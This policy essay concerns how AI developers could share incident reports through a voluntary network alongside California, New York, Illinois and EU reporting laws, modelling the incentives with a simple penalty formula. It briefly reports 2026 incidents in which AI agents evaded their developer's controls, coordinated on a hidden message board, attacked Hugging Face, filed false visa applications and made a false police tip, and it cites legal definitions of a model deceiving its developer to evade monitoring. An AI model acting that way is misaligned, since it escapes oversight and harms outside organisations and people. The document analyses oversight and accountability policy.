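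Each member should name an officer who can send the first report without anyone's clearance. Lawyers tend to take over the written record after an incident, and few companies would let an engineer write freely to competitors during a lawsuit. The lawyers should therefore approve the report form once, in advance, and have no veto over its use. The officer shouldn't be whoever runs the technical response, since that person will be busy. The officer also needs deputies, because an incident may well start while the officer is on holiday. New York will require large developers to register a first, second and third contact, though only to answer officials' questions.

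The form can be very short. California and New York both ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Both let the developer amend its report later. If the network asks for the same four items and adds a line on what others should check, an engineer has to write only one account for the states and the network. The cause can follow a month or two later, under a separate deadline. This saves time during the emergency and avoids the premature explanations that worry the Forum. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes OpenAI's apology to Australia, in which the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

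When a member sends or receives a serious warning, it should immediately stop deleting the relevant logs. This includes recipients because several of them may have the same problem without knowing it. Even if lawyers keep an investigator's conclusions out of writing, the logs will let somebody else reach those conclusions later. Instead of sending the logs to the hub, members could send a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. Altering the file changes its hash, so an investigator could check months later that the logs were still the originals.

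### Investigators, reserve staff and exercises

A network with a standing outside investigator is more likely to catch a member that stays silent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each chose an investigator and agreed on the scope of the investigation after their incidents. A network should settle the scope before any incident, with the same terms for every member.

The audit terms in Illinois's new law, SB 315, would also suit a network's incident investigations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law will require large developers to undergo an independent audit of their compliance with it every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can make it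 read sensitive documents on site and restrict note-taking. In a network, the hub rather than the developer should hire and pay the investigator, because an auditor that a developer pays will usually want that developer to hire it again.

Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Accountants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If one failure hit six developers in the same week, they would all call the same few people, so a network should have an investigator on retainer.

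Reserve staff would help the hub with the same kind of emergency. In the earlier example, two analysts needed six days to read 120 reports. With ten trained reserves helping them, they would need one day. The reserves could come from universities or the hub's former employees. Members' engineers would be a poor choice, since they would have their own incidents to handle and would be reading competitors' reports. The Forum advises institutions to match their response staff to the volume and severity of incidents they expect. A hub should plan for every member reporting on the same day, even if a normal month brings only a handful of reports.

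Joint exercises can show which of these arrangements work. The Forum says organisations with tested, written procedures and existing contacts outside the company respond better than those that improvise. It offers no data, but the Medicare case suggests why testing helps. A test message to the Australian agency's mailbox would have shown that an urgent warning could go unread there for almost 36 hours. Exercises should therefore include some organisations outside the network.

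Exercises should also begin with ambiguous evidence. If the hub opens by telling a member that its agent has broken into another company, it tests only whether the member can report an incident, which is easier than recognising one. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but its leaders didn't recognise what the signs meant. A better exercise would start with one odd log entry and measure how long it took to reach the reporting officer. No exercise can reproduce the fear of a real lawsuit, so good results show that a member can report quickly but are only weak evidence that it would want to.

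### Members that conceal incidents

A network needs a written penalty for concealing incidents, and it should be easier to carry out than expulsion. A member could first lose access to detailed analyses and forfeit part of a bond. If the concealment was deliberate, the hub could also tell the other members and those affected. An independent panel should decide each case, since the member's competitors would have an interest in the outcome.

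The rule on reporting deadlines should treat late detection differently from concealment, using the dates in the logs to tell them apart. It should also penalize a member less for reporting its own incident late than for having outsiders discover it. Otherwise, a member that misses the deadline by a day has an incentive to keep hiding the incident.

When several members have made the same mistake, each may wait for another to admit it. The network could discourage this by waiving the whole penalty for the first member to report and only part of it for the others. Each member would then have to worry that a competitor would report first. Competition authorities use the same method against cartels, often letting the first firm to confess escape a fine.

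### Adding a legal penalty

A network can take from a member only what that member agreed to put at stake. A *mandatory backstop*, a legal reporting duty that applies where voluntary reporting might fail, adds a penalty from outside. If F is the legal penalty for concealing an incident, a member reports when

c ≤ p·(δV + F)

In the serious failure described earlier, c = 6, δ = 0.9 and V = 5, so a member excluded from the network would lose 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If a member that doesn't report has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, its total loss when caught must be at least 6 / 0.5 = 12 to make reporting worthwhile, so F must be at least 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. If the chance is 90 per cent, the total loss need only be about 6.7, and F about 2.2.

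A safe harbour lowers c, which is on the other side of the formula. The table shows the smallest penalty that would make the member report, with and without a safe harbour that halves c.

| Chance of getting caught | c = 6 | c = 3, with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | None needed |

Kolt and colleagues propose both legal protection for developers that take part and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Judging by the table, this would work much better than a penalty alone. But legal protection can't stop customers from leaving. If legal risk makes up only 2 of the 6, even perfect protection leaves c at 4.

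The formula also assumes that the member would pay the penalty soon. A fine that comes after four years of litigation will deter a member less, particularly one that might not survive that long. In a long emergency, when δ falls to 0.7 and V to 1.67, membership is worth so little that the penalty at a 50 per cent chance of detection would have to rise from 7.5 to about 10.8.

By this standard, the American penalties look far too small. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's limit is $1 million. In the earlier example, a leaked report cost the owners of a $500 billion company $5 billion. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). That would be €600 million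 for a company with €20 billion in turnover. An executive at the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than the fine.

Governments can also raise the chance of detection. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models, has an inbox where those developers' employees and contractors can report violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The office can also demand information from a developer and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), so a developer that is asked directly cannot simply stay silent.

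### What four laws require

A legal penalty does nothing for incidents that the law doesn't cover. California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
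- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

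| | Deadline | Recipient | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | An annual report from 2029 |
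| EU AI Act and its code | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Nothing as a matter of routine |

All three states also give developers only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the 72-hour period starts the same way in Illinois as in New York. The date of the first Illinois report comes from Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

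None of the four laws does much to warn other developers. An annual summary could arrive a year after the incident, and it has to leave out anything that would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. A voluntary network would still have to send the warnings even if every developer obeyed all four.

### Hugging Face under the American and European rules

California officials said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. Only the deception category leaves much room for argument, since the agents used a hidden message board and got round OpenAI's controls. But somebody would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and materially increased a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator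 who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known breakouts by AI agents has clearly met the American definition, so California's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, may contain very little. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

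OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission of their incidents before making them public, officials told Reuters (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). OpenAI later sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, though the Commission wouldn't say when (ABC Color, *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, 2026).

The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The harm may not have been serious enough, and some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to models that a developer is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does apply once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported in October that the office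 had not found a breach.

The companies first briefed the Commission shortly before its powers to fine them took effect on 2 August. This is modest evidence that a duty can prompt reports even when its scope is uncertain, because a developer unsure whether the law applied had good reason to be careful. The American definition so clearly excludes most incidents that a developer can safely stay silent about them.

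OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 and has called for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not Anthropic's stray visa applications or its false tip to the police. The monitoring described in the quoted wording also may not include reporting what is found.

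### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for improving the state and EU rules:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
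6. Test safe harbours that encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two would make far more events subject to legal penalties. Investigations, better attribution and preserved data would make incidents harder to hide. Attribution may be the most neglected of these. When Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, nobody outside OpenAI could readily tell whose agent it was. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim could contact the developer immediately, and the developer would have little to gain by keeping quiet.

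The last recommendation addresses the gap the four laws leave. A government could follow this recommendation by passing de-identified lessons to a voluntary hub, which would already know whom to warn.

### After the White House's demand

In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from developers and expected them to make amends to those affected and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force did not specify a penalty or a way to check who complied. A developer could therefore expect trouble if it reported but faced only a vague threat if it stayed silent.

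Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). At its first meeting, the task force planned procedures for laboratories to warn the government about security breaches and other problems, but did not discuss new laws or regulations (UA.News, *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks*). It met again on 12 November. Emil Michael, the defence official who runs the reporting process, described progress on national standards (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), but there is no sign that he has finished them. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

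The task force also changed its approach at the November meeting. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that it had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that companies would report them (Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). That would lower c, which is probably more useful than another warning. But a limit on federal agencies wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and an investigation can easily last longer than a year. The chairman of the FTC, which has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, also sits on the task force, so a developer's lawyers would want a written promise about what he could do with a report.

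A finished federal process could replace some of the state duties. California and New York can both accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer that chose the substitute would break state law by failing to follow it, so federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could become binding on that developer.

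### Whether legal duties discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum objects to combining the two systems mainly because it expects members to share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to legal reporting duties. It also argues that broad mandatory rules would discourage early warnings and bury serious reports under trivial ones. It accepts some mandatory reporting but wants the law to cover only clearly defined incidents.

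Suppose a developer tells the network on 5 July that its agents have been behaving oddly, and on 25 July it realises that this was the start of a critical safety incident. California requires developers to report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. A prosecutor could use the developer's own warning to argue that it had discovered the incident on 5 July and missed the 20 July deadline. Other members would learn to wait until they were certain before warning anyone.

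European aviation has combined mandatory and voluntary reporting since November 2015 under Regulation 376/2014. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours, and their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. Every organisation must also run a voluntary system for hazards not on the list. If a voluntary report points to a possible safety risk, the organisation must pass the details to the authority. The two channels therefore lead to the same regulator, which is what the Forum fears.

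The regulation makes up for this by protecting people who report. Except under criminal law, authorities may not start proceedings over an inadvertent violation they learned of only through a report. Employers may not punish staff for reporting. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The European aviation system is good evidence that legal duties and candid reporting can coexist, but it doesn't show that AI developers would react in the same way. It mainly protects individual staff, while an AI network mostly needs companies to admit their failures. Aviation authorities can also learn about many events from radar and other crews. The system's existence also doesn't show how much airlines withhold.

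*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar combination for AI, plus a public reporting channel and an independent investigation agency. The main dispute is over near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, while GovAI would require developers to report them.

The events of 2026 support GovAI's position on agents that have got out of their developer's systems. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no public sign that any voluntary channel carried them to other developers. The Forum's worry about the volume of reports is more convincing for attempts that a control blocked. The law could require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and leave the reporting of blocked attempts to the network. It should also bar prosecutors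 from using an early voluntary warning to prove that a developer missed a deadline. That would remove much of the risk the Forum describes without letting a developer escape its duty by keeping quiet.

### A checklist for judging a network

Anyone thinking of joining, funding or relying on a network can ask for most of the following before an emergency.

- **The agreement.** It should cover members' own failures and near misses, and start the deadline when a member reasonably believes something has happened.
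- **The reporting officers.** Each member should have one, with deputies, and written authority to report without clearance. Try calling one at a weekend.
- **Last year's numbers.** Ask how many reports described members' own failures, and how the hub estimated its capture rate. If members admitted nothing serious in a quiet year, don't expect them to start in a crisis.
- **The first reports.** Ask how many arrived before the member knew the cause. If none did, members are probably waiting until they have finished investigating.
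- **The investigator's contract.** It should say which dates and records the investigator can examine without asking for new permission.
- **The plan for a flood of reports.** The hub should be able to name its reserve staff and say how many reports they can read in a day.
- **The last exercise.** Ask what went wrong. If nothing did, the exercise was probably too easy.
- **The penalty for concealment.** Find out who decides, and whether a member that confesses late is better off than one that outsiders catch.
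- **Legal advice.** Members should know which laws apply to the same incident, what protection their reports have, and what they will do if the 2015 Act lapses.
- **Warnings to outsiders.** The hub should have a tested way of reaching the organisations that a member's agent has harmed, even if they don't belong to the network.
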